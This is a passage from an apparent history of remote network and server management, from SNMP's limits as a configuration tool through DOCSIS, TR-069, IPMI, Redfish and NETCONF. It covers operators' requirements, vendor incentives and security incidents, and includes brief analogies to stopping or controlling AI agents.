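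These were mistakes in vendors' code, not in the protocol, and many were in the code that decoded ASN.1, the data notation SNMP shared with CMIP. Better authentication would not have prevented all of them, because a device has to decode at least part of a message before it can check who sent it. Turning off write access would not have been enough either, because the flaws also affected read requests. The episode gave operators another reason to restrict SNMP, but it can't explain why they had avoided using it for changes during the previous decade.

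### Why one change takes many messages

Reading individual variables works well in SNMP, because an error counter is useful by itself. Changing a network usually involves setting many variables in several tables, and some combinations of old and new values don't work.

A single set message applies either all of its changes or none. This helps, but MacFaden and colleagues warn that it is not enough, because a real change may cover several tables or devices. Some devices also restrict the number and order of variables in a message. Others require all the settings for an operation to arrive in one message because they cannot link separate messages. A manager that handles equipment from several vendors has to account for which devices behave in which way.

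When a change takes several messages, either the device or the manager has to track its progress and undo the finished part if a later part fails. If the device does this, its software is more complicated than software that runs typed commands. If the manager does it, it needs a record of every old value and a working connection to the device, but the change itself may have broken that connection.

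Lost replies cause further trouble. If a device carries out a set request but the network loses the reply, the manager sends the request again. This is harmless if the request assigns a fixed value, such as "port state = down". But if the request creates a table row, the second attempt may fail because the row already exists, and the manager can't easily tell whether its first attempt created the row or someone else did.

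A device may also accept a request long before it has finished acting on it. MacFaden and colleagues imagine a motor that is told to reverse direction. The device reports success, but the motor takes some seconds to slow down, so a manager that reads the same variable again during that time gets the old direction. Careful designers use separate variables for the desired and actual state, as the standard table of network ports does, but some designers did not.

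Even a successful change might not last. Some devices saved new settings permanently as soon as they accepted them, while others lost them at the next restart. On some devices, the operator had to set a vendor's private variable to save changes to standard ones, so a management program that used only standard variables could appear to work until the device restarted and lost the changes.

### A change that fails halfway

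A virtual network, or VLAN, lets one switch carry several separate networks. Suppose two payroll computers in VLAN 48 are connected to different Cisco switches, A and B, which share one list of VLANs. The operator wants to move both computers to a new VLAN, number 11. The steps below follow Cisco's instructions.

| Step | What the manager does | Situation if everything stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that nobody else is editing the list of VLANs | No change |
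| 2 | Sets the edit command to 2, "copy", and leaves its name as owner | The switch holds a working copy, which it will discard when a timer runs out |
| 3 | Creates a row for VLAN 11 and sets its type, name and identifying number | Only the working copy has changed |
| 4 | Sets the edit command to 3, "apply", and keeps reading the status until it is "succeeded" | VLAN 11 exists but is empty |
| 5 | Sets the edit command to 4, "release" | The same, and other people can edit the list |
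| 6 | Sets the VLAN of the port on switch A to 11 | The computers are in different VLANs |
| 7 | Sets the VLAN of the port on switch B to 11 | The change is complete |

Cisco's design handles failures in the first half well. The switch checks the working copy for consistency before applying it, and the status variable distinguishes seven kinds of error, including a list too big to store. If the manager crashes during step 3, the timer clears what it left behind.

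If switch B doesn't answer in step 7, the manager can safely try again. If B still doesn't reply, the payroll computers may be unable to reach each other. To undo the change, the manager has to put A's port back in VLAN 48, which it can do only if it recorded the old number. It then has to delete VLAN 11 by copying the list again, marking the row for destruction, applying and releasing. The copy will fail if a colleague has started another edit. Worse, if B carried out the request and only its reply was lost, the manager will delete VLAN 11 while B's port still belongs to it.

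A good management system could be programmed to record old values, wait for B to come back and check its actual state before deciding what to do. But someone had to write that logic, and most of it worked for only one vendor, because every variable the manager sets in this example is a private Cisco extension. Mass Open Cloud's *Setting vlan via snmp cisco* (2022), a page of notes from a cloud service run by universities, says the well-documented steps "still required trial and error" and that neither the variables nor the pattern matched those on TP-Link switches. According to the notes, an operator using TP-Link creates the VLAN directly, without a working copy, and then gives it a list of ports such as "1,3,5". On Cisco, the operator gives each port the number of a VLAN.

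A standard MIB module for VLANs had existed since August 1999, and MacFaden and colleagues quote from it as an example of good practice, but neither set of instructions uses it. Two pages are too few to show how common this was, but operators at a 2002 workshop described the same thing more generally.

### Configurations that operators could not save and replay

An operator who has misconfigured a router would like to restore last night's configuration. This is fairly simple with a command line, because on many devices the whole configuration is a text file that can be saved and reloaded.

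Schoenwaelder reports that operators usually couldn't retrieve a complete configuration through SNMP, because it covered only some of a device's features. What they did retrieve often mixed settings with the current state of the device. For example, a routing table can contain both routes that the operator entered and routes that the router learned from its neighbours. Only the operator's routes belong in a backup, because restoring the learned routes too may make temporary routes permanent.

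SNMP's way of naming variables made this worse. In Cisco's example, the fifth port on the switch has index number 6, so the manager must look up that number before changing the port. Changing a device's hardware could also change such names, so a saved list of variables might no longer match the device.

### The workshop of June 2002

By 2001, operators were telling IETF participants that the IETF's work didn't address their needs, especially for configuration. The IAB, by then called the Internet Architecture Board, invited operators and protocol developers to a workshop in Reston, Virginia, from 4 to 6 June 2002. The 25 people listed in Schoenwaelder's report include staff from the network operators AT&T and Deutsche Telekom, equipment makers such as Cisco, Nortel and Ericsson, and several universities.

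The participants first split into two groups. The protocol developers listed the strengths and weaknesses of the available technologies, while the operators listed needs that nobody had properly met. Everyone then discussed the results together. The two groups sometimes disagreed, and for most recommendations the report gives the level of agreement among operators and among developers separately.

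The operators ended up with fourteen requirements:

1. Management technology should be easy to use.
2. Devices should clearly separate configuration, current state and statistics.
3. Operators should be able to fetch each of these separately and compare them between devices.
4. Operators should be able to configure the network as a whole, not just individual devices.
5. One transaction should be able to cover several devices.
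6. Given two configurations, software should be able to work out how to get from one to the other with the least disruption.
7. There should be a standard way to save and restore configurations.
8. It should be easy to check configurations for consistency over time and between the two ends of a link.
9. Operators keep central databases of their configurations, and the common parts of these should have a standard structure.
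10. Ordinary text tools for comparing files and tracking versions should work on configurations, so devices shouldn't reorder entries arbitrarily.
11. Access control should follow people's roles and give each of them only the access they need.
12. Operators should be able to check access control lists for consistency across devices.
13. Sending a configuration to a device should be separate from activating it, and a device should be able to hold several.
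14. Access control should work by item of data or by task, depending on the job.

About half the items on this list involve handling a configuration as a document that people can store, compare and restore. Three items concern access control, and none mentions encryption, though the workshop's joint conclusions did include a request for secure transport. SNMPv3 had existed for more than four years by then, so if security had been the only obstacle, operators would probably have asked mainly for products that supported SNMPv3.

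The operators and developers also listed 20 properties of SNMP, most of them complaints. SNMP access sometimes crashed devices or returned wrong data. MIB modules contained many variables that operators never looked at, and read like "a list of ingredients without a recipe". SNMP's designers had made the protocol simple for the device, but not for the people who had to use it or add it to equipment. It worked reasonably well for small devices whose vendor also supplied the management software. Operators were fairly satisfied with SNMP for monitoring, apart from slow transfers of large tables, MIB modules that arrived late, and notifications that often contained too little information.

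This evidence is limited because nobody counted devices or measured how often operators used set requests, and the organisers chose the participants. IETF's *Highlights from the IAB Workshop Network Management*, a set of slides from the following month, says that operators of company networks were "clearly under-represented". It suggests that these operators may have relied more on packaged graphical tools and less on their own scripts, so they might have put different things on the list. The slides also describe the protocol expertise as heavy on SNMP. This makes the criticism of SNMP more credible, because many of the critics had spent years working on it, but it weakens the workshop's conclusions about the alternatives.

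MacFaden and colleagues were more positive. In a guide published a month before the workshop report, they wrote that engineers had successfully used SNMP to configure a broad range of devices and networks. One of the guide's four authors, David Partain, had also been at the workshop. The two documents can both be right if SNMP configuration worked when someone designed the data model, the device and the management software to work together, which the guide recommends where possible. But most operators bought these things from different companies, as a standard was supposed to let them do.

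### Why vendors put their command lines first

Operators at the workshop felt that vendors were slow to implement MIB modules. The modules sometimes lagged by years, which forced operators to use the command line for anything new. The delays affected modules for both monitoring and configuration.

SNMP was seldom used to change equipment partly because vendors found support for it difficult to write, especially where tables had complicated links to each other. Vendors also added features faster than any committee could standardise the settings for them. A new feature needed an interface on the day it shipped, and the vendor's engineers could add a typed command without asking anyone.

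The workshop also found that vendors had a disincentive to offer SNMP equivalents for all their commands, because they saw no value in it. The command line already worked, and customers had to learn at least some of it to set up a new device. A complete SNMP version would have cost money and mainly helped other companies sell management software. It would also have made it easier for customers to replace the vendor's equipment with a competitor's. Schoenwaelder's report doesn't make this last point, but Schow comes close to it in the 2019 mailing-list discussion of SNMP and CMIP, recalling that device vendors mostly weren't interested in letting another company's software control their products and that some didn't publish their MIB modules at all.

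Schow also gives an example that complicates this explanation. One router company "named after a Cape Cod town", evidently Wellfleet, built its management around SNMP, with full-featured MIB modules and its own interface on top. The leading router company, evidently Cisco, offered SNMP for monitoring and a command line for configuration. Network engineers swapped Cisco's text files, quoted them to each other when troubleshooting, and used them for training. Wellfleet eventually added a command line, but by Schow's account it was too late. This is one person's memory, and many other things affected the competition between the two companies. Still, it suggests that customers had their own reasons to prefer text, and that a vendor could not count on benefiting from full support for SNMP.

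Operators were not especially happy with command lines either. The same command could behave differently on two devices from one vendor. Vendors also changed the output format between versions, which broke scripts that read it. The IETF slides list the ingredients of a typical home-made system, ending with "modems, tin cans, wet string", and add that many operators would like to believe there is a better way.

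### Why partial coverage sends people back

The workshop's first joint conclusion was that a programmatic interface must cover everything a device can do. Otherwise operators will not use it, because they will still need the command line.

Suppose an operator uses 100 settings on a router and can change 90 of them through SNMP and all 100 through the command line. The operator still needs scripts for the last ten, staff who know the commands, a way to store the text files and a way to control who may log in. Once all that exists, extending the scripts to the other 90 settings takes little work. Using SNMP for them would mean maintaining a second system, and the two systems' records of the router's current state might differ. So operators may make far fewer than 90 per cent of their changes through an interface that covers 90 per cent of the settings.

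Monitoring is different because each measurement is useful without the others. Traffic and error counts from every device give an operator a useful picture of the network, even without temperatures and memory use. This difference probably explains more of the gap between reading and writing than security does, at least by 2002. It also helps explain why a modest common set of variables was enough to make SNMP a success.

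The rule has exceptions. Some changes, such as disabling a port, can be made on their own, and an operator might welcome a standard command for them even if everything else is proprietary. A standard command to stop an AI agent may be useful in the same way, but a standard way to change only some of its permissions would leave its owner dependent on the vendor's console for the rest. SNMP configuration also worked where a buyer could require complete support for one type of device, as cable companies did with modems.

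Late modules, low use and weak incentives also reinforced one another. Operators didn't use SNMP for configuration because the coverage was poor. Vendors therefore saw no demand and worked on the command line instead, so coverage stayed poor. Standard modules often had few writable variables, so the useful ones were in vendors' private extensions, where a general-purpose management program couldn't rely on them.

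### Two alternatives that did not catch on

SNMP's weaknesses as a configuration tool were well known by the late 1990s, and two other designs addressed some of them. One was COPS-PR, the IETF's extension of the Common Open Policy Service protocol to carry configuration. It allowed only one manager at a time to control a given subject on a device, so two managers couldn't overwrite each other's work. If any part of a transaction failed, the device reported the failure and was supposed to return to its last good state. After a break in communication, the manager and the device resynchronized their records.

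In the payroll example, COPS-PR would have handled a failure inside one switch better than SNMP, but its transactions covered only single devices, so it would not have kept switches A and B consistent. Like SNMP, it presented a device as data instead of tasks. It also had no easy way to save and replay a configuration. More seriously, it had no standard data modules at the time of the workshop. None of the operators there used it, which was "hardly surprising" for something so new, according to the slides, but none was very interested in using it later.

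The Common Information Model (CIM), which the Distributed Management Task Force began in the mid-1990s, had a richer data model than SNMP. Its objects could have methods (operations such as "restart"), while SNMP had only variables. It also had a common text format for recording an object's state. But the relationships between its classes were complicated, and a developer had to understand them before adding anything. The standard provided for a query facility but did not specify the query language, so companies used their own. CIM products from different vendors were less likely to work together than SNMP products. By 2002, software companies mainly used CIM to organise data inside management systems, and few used it between a manager and a network device.

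COPS-PR had better transactions than SNMP, and CIM had better models, but neither gave operators a complete way to configure the equipment they already had. The workshop may have judged them too harshly, since few participants knew them well. But the operators' comments about use described their own networks.

### What the workshop recommended

The first recommendation was that the IETF stop forcing its working groups to provide writable MIB modules, though a group could still write one if it wanted to. This was an admission that the existing policy had failed, since requiring groups to define writable variables could not make vendors implement them or operators use them. The recommendation also spared specialists in fields such as routing from designing configuration variables that few people would use.

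Operators and protocol developers strongly agreed that the IETF should put its effort into standards for configuration. Operators also strongly favoured building on XML, a text format for structured data that some vendors already used for configurations, but the developers reached only rough consensus on it. The work that followed led to a new protocol, NETCONF. The participants expected SNMP to remain useful for monitoring and concluded that getting rid of it was "not an option".

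## Where remote control became standard: cable modems, home routers and servers

By 1999 cable companies could buy modems from more than one maker and reconfigure or restart them all through SNMP. Three years later, the workshop that Schoenwaelder reported gave cable modems as its example of equipment for which writable MIB modules were essential. Internet providers later gained similar control over home routers, and server owners gained a standard way to switch machines off remotely. The makers of this equipment had the usual reasons to keep their interfaces private, so something must have persuaded or forced them to adopt standard ones.

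### Cable modems

In the mid-1990s cable companies leased proprietary modems to their customers, and each kind worked only with matching equipment at the company's end. A group of large operators, including Comcast, Cox, TCI and Time Warner, wanted modems that would work on any of their networks. CableLabs, a research laboratory that cable operators fund jointly, adopted the name DOCSIS (Data Over Cable Service Interface Specification) for the project in December 1996, according to Next TV's *DOCSIS Testing Rides Past Wave 100*.

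DOCSIS specifies management along with signalling and security. A modem must contain an SNMP agent and support certain MIB modules, including their writable variables. One variable restarts the modem when a manager sets it to "true". Others set where the modem gets new software and when it installs it.

The design also avoids much of the trouble that SNMP caused on routers. Each time a modem starts, it downloads a configuration file from the operator. The file holds the customer's speed limits and can set SNMP variables. To change a customer's service, the operator prepares a new file and restarts the modem. If the change goes wrong, the old file is still on the server. A modem also has far fewer settings than a large router, so a standard could cover nearly everything an operator needed.

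CableLabs settled its certification plan in November 1997 and tested modems in batches called waves. Modems from Thomson and Toshiba were the first to pass, in March 1999, after the seventh wave. Next TV's *3Com Is the Only Winner In Latest DOCSIS Round* reports that 3Com passed in the eighth wave and ten other contenders failed. Next TV's *Five More Vendors Get DOCSIS Nods* reports that Motorola failed twice and kept trying. A maker that failed had to fix its modem and wait for another wave, because it could not sell an uncertified modem at retail.

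The operators could insist on all this because a cable modem is useless without a cable network, and a few large companies owned most of the networks in North America. A maker that refused had almost nobody else to sell to. CableLabs still tests management, checking DOCSIS 3.1 modems against a separate specification for the operator's management interface, and says the testing saves its members work.

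Vendors pay for the tests. CableLabs' *DOCSIS® Certification* lists a fee of $195,000 to submit a modem for the newest version, DOCSIS 4.0, and $95,000 to resubmit one, although an introductory offer lets makers correct their modems without paying again. Vendors also lost profit. By the end of the eighteenth wave of testing, CableLabs had certified 149 modems for DOCSIS 1.0. Next TV's *CableLabs Sews Up Wave 18* reports that 3Com, the only company to win certification in the eighth wave, was by then leaving the business because of poor margins and a glut of vendors. Router makers who worried that a common interface would make their products interchangeable were probably right.

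### Home routers

An Internet provider that supplies a million home routers wants to fix a wrong setting without talking a customer through it on the phone or sending a technician. The Broadband Forum, an industry consortium then called the DSL Forum, published a protocol for this in May 2004. Its formal name is the CPE WAN Management Protocol, but most people call it TR-069, after the number of the report that defines it. According to the history in Broadband Forum's *CPE WAN Management Protocol* (2013), the first editors came from two equipment makers, 2Wire and Westell, and later editors came from Cisco, Telecom Italia and two companies that sold management software.

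The provider runs a central server, and each router contacts it. This suits home equipment, which often sits behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections. A typical exchange runs as follows:

1. The router opens a connection to the server and identifies itself.
2. The server reads whatever settings it needs.
3. The server sends new values, and the router must apply all the values in a request or none of them.
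4. If the router needs new software, the server tells it what to download and from where.
5. The server restarts the router if necessary, and the router reports back afterwards.

If the provider can't wait for the router's next scheduled call, the server sends a short request for the router to call at once. The router therefore has to listen for such requests, and attackers later exploited this.

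The protocol needs few commands. *CPE WAN Management Protocol*, a summary by ericwu1997, lists ten basic commands that the server can use on a device, including those to get and set values, add and delete objects, download a file and reboot. The detail is in separate data models, as with SNMP. Vendors can add their own settings, but the names must begin with "X_" and a vendor identifier, so a provider can at least see which settings are private.

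Providers had less power over router makers than cable operators had over modem makers. In many countries, customers can buy their own router, so a maker could leave out TR-069 and still sell to them, but it lost the chance of bulk orders from providers that relied on the protocol. MikroTik can serve both markets because its support for the protocol comes as a separate package, which its *TR-069* describes as typically of use to Internet providers. Providers tested routers before buying them, and the Broadband Forum later added a certification programme that used the University of New Hampshire's interoperability laboratory.

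The Broadband Forum published TR-369 (the User Services Platform) in 2018. OpenWrt's *TR-069 / CWMP* calls it the successor to TR-069. TR-369 lets several controllers with different permissions manage a router, whereas TR-069 allows only one server. The provider might manage the broadband connection, for example, while another company manages the Wi-Fi. The connection can stay open so that commands arrive immediately, and the messages use a compact binary format instead of XML. TR-369 keeps the main data model that TR-069 devices used, so vendors did not have to define all their settings again. That probably made the change much easier than the abandoned move from SNMP to CMIP would have been. TR-069 remained in existence, and the Broadband Forum issued a corrected version in June 2020.

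### Servers

Before 1998, each server maker had its own way of monitoring hardware. This tended to tie customers to one vendor, according to *Understanding IPMI* in the trade publication ServerWatch. Intel (1998) announced the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) with Dell, Hewlett-Packard and NEC in February of that year. The first version mainly standardised access to hardware such as temperature sensors, fans and power supplies. Version 1.5, which Intel (2001) announced in March of that year, added standard control over an ordinary network.

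IPMI's commands go to the baseboard management controller, or BMC, the second small computer that many servers use for out-of-band control. More than 70 companies had adopted IPMI by the 2001 announcement. They paid no royalties and got a conformance test suite, but ran the tests themselves. Chip makers sold controllers with IPMI software and development kits, so server makers didn't have to build much of it themselves.

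Vendors wrote this standard without a group of buyers forcing them to, partly because Intel sold processors to competing server makers and lost little if customers could switch between them. Dell, Hewlett-Packard and NEC had more to lose, but a common interface probably made Intel-based servers more attractive to companies used to larger, more expensive machines.

The Distributed Management Task Force (DMTF) released IPMI's successor, Redfish, on 4 August 2015 (DMTF, 2015). Redfish uses ordinary web requests and a common text format, JSON, so administrators can control servers with tools they already know. Microsoft, a very large buyer of servers, helped lead the work alongside the main server makers. In 2020 IPMI's four promoters announced that they planned no more updates and encouraged people to consider a more modern interface such as Redfish (Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters*,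 2020). DMTF still extends Redfish several times a year, and its *Redfish Schema Bundle Readme* (2026) is dated 2 April.

### One power-off request

To switch off a server that has stopped responding in a distant data centre, the owner's software logs in to the server's BMC, which has its own network address and runs on standby power. The software then sends a web request for the `ComputerSystem.Reset` action, with a `ResetType` field that specifies the kind of reset. Lenovo's *POST*, a page of instructions for programmers, lists eight permitted values for this field, including `GracefulShutdown` and `ForceOff`. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Computersystem resource definitions of iLO 6 v1.69* describes the same action and also lists `GracefulShutdown`.

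| Request to the BMC | If the server is working | If its operating system has crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the power state | "On" | "On" |
| `GracefulShutdown` | The operating system closes its programs and switches the server off | The BMC may accept the request, but the server stays on |
| `ForceOff` | The power goes off at once and unsaved work is lost | The power goes off at once |
| Read the power state again | "Off" | "Off" |

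The IPMI equivalent of `ForceOff` is the Chassis Control command with the value 0. Intel's specification describes it as an emergency action that does not shut the operating system down cleanly. The specification also lets the BMC report success before carrying out the command, so a careful manager reads the power state afterwards. The reply includes a flag that shows whether the BMC tried to change the power and failed. An emergency stop for AI agents would need the same check.

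The BMC's other functions also keep working after a crash. The owner can still read temperatures and the hardware event log, and can turn the machine back on. The owner can also send a diagnostic interrupt, which asks the operating system to save a record of its memory, but this works only if enough of the operating system has survived. The owner can't do any of this remotely if the BMC itself has frozen or its network connection has failed.

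IPMI can also restart a server without a request. Software on the main system has to keep resetting a countdown timer, called a watchdog. If the software hangs, the timer runs out and the BMC restarts the server or cuts its power, depending on how the owner configured it. This works even when the network connection is broken, but it may also restart a healthy server if the software is slow to reset the timer.

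IPMI defines 13 commands for the server as a whole, but only three are mandatory on an ordinary server board. One reports the server's capabilities, one reports its status, and the third, Chassis Control, changes its power state. Chassis Control has six actions, of which only power down, power up and hard reset are mandatory.

### Private extensions

Outside this small core, servers from different makers vary much more. IPMI reserved command numbers for vendors' own use, and ADMIN describes the result as a "myriad" of proprietary extensions. Redfish gives vendors a designated place for their additions. DMTF's *ComputerSystem.v1_28_0*, a 2026 definition of what a manager can do with a server, has six standard actions and a separate field for the vendor's own.

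Putting private extensions in a marked place makes them easier to find, but software still has to support each one separately. OpenBMC, which develops open-source software for BMCs, discourages such extensions. According to its *Redfish OEM Schemas*, they tend to be lower in quality and less tested than standard features, since fewer people have the machines to test them on.

Some standard features also differ between vendors. Ironic is an open-source program that installs software on physical servers, often by presenting a disk image over the network as if someone had inserted a disc. In *On redfish-virtual-media vs idrac-redfish-virtual-media*, a 2021 mailing-list discussion, an Ironic developer complained that the program's general Redfish driver could not do this on Dell servers, even though Dell supported both Redfish and virtual discs. Someone from Dell replied that its servers needed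 an additional Dell library. In *Breaking (for us) underlying schema/behavior change and what do we do?*, another developer described new firmware from several vendors that followed the Redfish data model more closely, which broke Ironic's way of choosing a permanent start-up disk. The old method had worked on many servers, but it was apparently never an intended use of the standard.

These complaints suggest that a buyer can rely on Redfish more for turning servers off than for installing software on them, though they don't show how common such problems are.

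### Why vendors went along

| | Cable modems | Home routers | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Operators funded CableLabs, and vendors paid for certification | Forum members funded the standard, and vendors built it into routers they sold to providers | Vendors developed the standard, and customers paid for the BMC in the price of a server |
| Who tested | CableLabs | Providers, and later an independent laboratory | Mostly the vendors |
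| Commands needed | SNMP's get and set, with many standard variables | About ten | Three mandatory IPMI commands, or one Redfish action for power |
| A vendor that did not comply | Could not sell its modems at retail | Lost orders from providers | Faced no formal penalty, but risked losing customers |

Pressure from a few large buyers explains the spread of remote control well for cable modems and fairly well for home routers. It doesn't explain IPMI well, because IPMI spread before cloud companies bought servers on anything like today's scale. Strong buyers can evidently make vendors adopt a control standard, but vendors sometimes adopt one without that pressure if it costs little to implement and covers only a small part of what their products do.

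Certification seems to matter more as the standard grows. Two server makers can hardly disagree about what "off" means, so self-testing was probably good enough for power control. It has been less successful for virtual discs and start-up settings. DMTF offers free tools that check a server against the Redfish specification, but the only conformance programme listed on its website is for DASH, a standard for desktop and mobile computers. Buyers can partly make up for this by writing a profile, a machine-readable list of the Redfish features they require, and using a DMTF tool to check whether a server meets it.

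In all three cases, the standard covered a complete job. A cable operator could manage a modem without using its maker's interface, and a server owner who only wanted to cut the power needed nothing beyond the standard. This fits the experience with routers, where partial coverage sent operators back to the command line. The cable case shows that SNMP's set message was usable for configuration when the device was simple, the operator could fall back on a complete file, and someone enforced the specification. SNMP's technical faults made configuration harder, but they can't fully explain why so few operators used it to configure routers.

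Customers may not have been decisive for Redfish either. DMTF had an earlier standard for server hardware called SMASH, based on the complicated Common Information Model, and now lists it as a legacy standard. Many of the same companies made and bought servers in both the SMASH and Redfish periods. Redfish's use of familiar web tools, which DMTF's president emphasised at its launch, probably explains much of the difference in outcome.

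### What attackers did with shared control

A common control interface lets attackers use the same method on many machines. IPMI 2.0 had a serious weakness of this kind. When someone tries to log in under a valid user name, the BMC sends back a value calculated from that user's password before verifying who they are. An attacker can then test millions of guesses against this value offline. The security researcher Dan Farmer publicised this and other problems in 2013. Unlike the SNMP flaws disclosed in 2002, this one was in the specification, so even a BMC that followed the standard exactly was vulnerable.

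The best-known attack on home routers began on 27 November 2016, when about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany lost Internet, telephone or television service. The attackers were trying to enlarge Mirai, a network of hijacked devices used to flood other companies' systems with traffic. They sent messages to port 7547, where many routers listen for requests to connect to their TR-069 server. On some models this port also accepted commands from TR-064, an older protocol meant only for use inside the home. One TR-064 command sets the address of the router's time server. The attackers replaced the address with a line of code, and vulnerable routers ran it.

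Deutsche Telekom's routers did not run the code, but the flood of requests made them fail. British police arrested a man at Luton airport the following February, and in July a court in Cologne gave him a suspended sentence. He said a telecommunications company in Liberia had paid him to build the network so that he could attack a competitor.

Remote management also helped repair the routers. Deutsche Telekom filtered the hostile traffic, prepared new software with the routers' manufacturer and told customers to unplug their routers briefly. When the routers restarted, they downloaded the new software automatically.

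## NETCONF and YANG: a configuration standard built from operators' requirements, 2003 to 2014

Large routers were harder to bring under a common control interface than modems or servers, because they have far more settings and no group of buyers could force their makers to agree on those settings. In March 2001 someone asked a group of network operators how many had SNMP's set operation enabled, and no one raised a hand. *NetConf* (Bush, Heasley and colleagues, 2003), a set of slides for a conference of North American operators, reports that the network management specialists were "Shocked!" The slides don't say how many people were in the room, but the result fits what operators told the 2002 workshop. The IETF responded with the Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF) and later with YANG, a language for writing data models.

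### How the complaints became a design

With NETCONF, a manager and a device exchange XML documents over a secure connection, normally SSH, which many operators already used for typing commands. The version in *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues, 2011) at least partly meets most of the operators' requirements.

| What operators wanted in 2002 | What NETCONF offers |
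|---|---|
| Settings kept apart from current state and statistics | `get-config` returns settings only, and `get` returns state as well |
| A standard way to save and restore a configuration | The manager can fetch the configuration as XML text and send it back |
| Sending a configuration without activating it | A device can hold a draft, which the operator activates later |
| No half-finished changes | A device that can't apply a whole draft must keep its old configuration |
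| Security that fits existing passwords and keys | The connection can use the device's existing logins |
| Transactions across several devices | Locks and provisional changes, which a manager can combine into something close to a transaction |
| Full coverage of the device's features | The protocol can closely mirror the device's own interface |

The last row had the largest consequences. A vendor could expose the settings behind its typed commands largely unchanged, under its own names, instead of writing a separate set of SNMP variables. Enns and colleagues expected this to reduce vendors' costs and give customers new features sooner. It also met the workshop's demand for full coverage, but it delayed agreement on common names.

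### What Juniper contributed

Much of the design came from the router maker Juniper Networks. *How Did NETCONF Start on Software Gone Wild* (2017), the notes to a podcast interview, recounts that Phil Shafer designed Juniper's operating system, Junos, in 1997 with the command line on top of an internal programming interface. Outside programs could use the same interface, so Juniper didn't have to build a second one. Juniper introduced the interface to customers as JUNOScript in January 2001. Shafer described it to the IETF that July in *Network Management using an XML-based RPC* (2001).

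Shafer and Enns (2002) published a fuller account, *JUNOScript*, less than three months after the workshop. JUNOScript already had locks, draft configurations, a way to check a draft without activating it, and provisional changes that expired. *XML-based Network Management Tools BOF* (2003), a set of slides from that June, covers the different XML interfaces of Juniper, Cisco, 2Wire and NextHop.

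In February 2003, nine people proposed a common protocol in *XMLCONF Configuration Protocol* (Enns, 2003). Three of them worked for Cisco and two, including Enns, the editor, worked for Juniper. In April, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which manages the IETF's technical work, announced a proposed working group (*WG Review*, 2003). Enns also edited the first NETCONF standard, published in December 2006 (*NETCONF Configuration Protocol*, Enns, 2006).

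Juniper probably benefited mainly from having less to build than its competitors. NETCONF kept some of JUNOScript's tag names, such as `confirmed` and `confirm-timeout`, although it changed the timeout's unit from minutes to seconds. Juniper's *Understanding the NETCONF XML Management Protocol* explains that NETCONF messages to its routers carry Junos's own configuration data, so the company did not have to rename its settings either.

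Juniper had to accept some changes. JUNOScript signalled success only by not returning an error, which Shafer and Enns admitted might hide some failures. NETCONF returns an explicit `ok`. The podcast notes call NETCONF "watered-down" compared with Junos. In a comment below the notes, a participant in the early work praises Shafer's group for gracefully handling the committee's "improvements" and says a few of them probably did improve the protocol.

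Other vendors had to change more. On Cisco's main operating system, typed commands took effect immediately, so there was no draft to commit. To match Juniper, Cisco would have had to change how its devices stored and applied settings. The 2003 proposal did not require this, because it made both drafts and locks optional. The finished standard required locks but left drafts optional.

A vendor could therefore support NETCONF without giving operators much of what they had asked for. A Cisco employee posting on the company's forum as aradford dates Cisco's first NETCONF support to 2004 and says it "did not really have a data model". Managers still sent and received pieces of command-line text, which their software had to interpret much as before.

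### Changing a configuration step by step

NETCONF keeps configurations in what it calls datastores. The running datastore holds the active configuration, and every device has one. Some devices also have a candidate datastore, which holds a draft, and a startup datastore, which they load when they restart. On a device with a candidate datastore, a careful change runs as follows:

1. The manager locks the running and candidate datastores so that nobody else can change them.
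2. It sends new settings to the candidate with `edit-config`. The active configuration stays the same.
3. It sends `validate`, and the device checks the draft for errors. A device that supports this command must check at least the syntax.
4. It sends `commit`, and the device makes the draft its running configuration. If the device can't apply every change, it applies none of them.
5. It releases the locks.

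If the manager crashes before step 4, its session ends, and the device releases the locks and discards the draft. Cisco's private SNMP variables protected a switch's list of VLANs in a similar way, but NETCONF can protect a device's whole configuration.

Validation can catch a misspelled setting or a reference to something that doesn't exist, but it can't show that the operator chose the right settings. Some valid configurations cut the device off from its manager.

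### A faulty change that undoes itself

NETCONF has an optional feature called confirmed commit. The device applies a draft configuration provisionally and starts a timer, set to 600 seconds by default, which the manager can change. If the manager doesn't send a second commit before the timer runs out, the device must restore its previous configuration.

Suppose an operator drafts a filter so that a router in another city will accept management traffic from only a few addresses, but accidentally leaves out the manager's own address. The filter is valid, so the router accepts the draft. The manager then requests a confirmed commit with a 120-second timeout.

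| Time | Router | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Applies the new filter, keeps a copy of the old configuration and starts the timer | Waits for a reply, which the filter may already be blocking |
| 1 to 119 seconds | Rejects the manager's traffic | Tries to reach the router, fails, and so can't confirm the change |
| 120 seconds | Restores the old configuration | Still has no connection |
| Soon afterwards | Accepts the manager's traffic again | Reconnects and finds the old filter in place |

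The router restores its old configuration if it doesn't receive the manager's confirmation, so a broken connection can't prevent the recovery and the operator doesn't have to send anyone to the site. It also does this if it restarts before the manager has confirmed, or if it detects that the manager's session has ended.

Sometimes the operator expects to lose the session, for instance when changing the address the manager uses to reach the router. The manager can then attach a token to the provisional commit, and anyone who presents that token in a new session can confirm the change before the timer runs out.

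Lost replies do less harm in NETCONF than they did in SNMP. If the reply to the provisional commit is lost, the manager can leave the change unconfirmed, and the router will return to a known configuration. If the reply to the confirming commit is lost, the manager has to wait for the timeout and then read the running configuration to find out whether the router kept the change.

Confirmed commit doesn't protect against every mistake. A change may disconnect customers while the manager's connection keeps working, so Shafer and Enns recommended testing the network before confirming. A script that confirms immediately, without tests, protects the operator only against being locked out. A short timeout leaves little time for tests, while a long one lets a serious mistake last longer. With the default setting, a router could be unreachable for ten minutes.

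The method works because a router can store its complete configuration and return to it. An AI agent's host could likewise restore the agent's old permissions if nobody confirmed a change, but it couldn't take back a payment the agent had made in the meantime.

Confirmed commits also help with the two payroll computers that the operator wanted to move to VLAN 11. The manager can load and validate the change on switches A and B, then commit it provisionally on both. If B doesn't answer, the manager lets A's timer run out, and A returns to VLAN 48 without the manager needing to remember the old number. A gap remains if the manager confirms the change on A and then loses contact with B, because A will keep the new VLAN and B will go back to the old one. The 2003 proposal called complete transactions across several devices "prohibitively expensive" and aimed only to make such gaps fewer and shorter.

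### YANG

The 2003 proposal left the settings to each vendor because configuration data was still proprietary. A separate effort was expected to standardise them later. According to the IETF's *YANG Takes Off in the Industry* (2014), a working group on data models started only in 2008 and published YANG in 2010.

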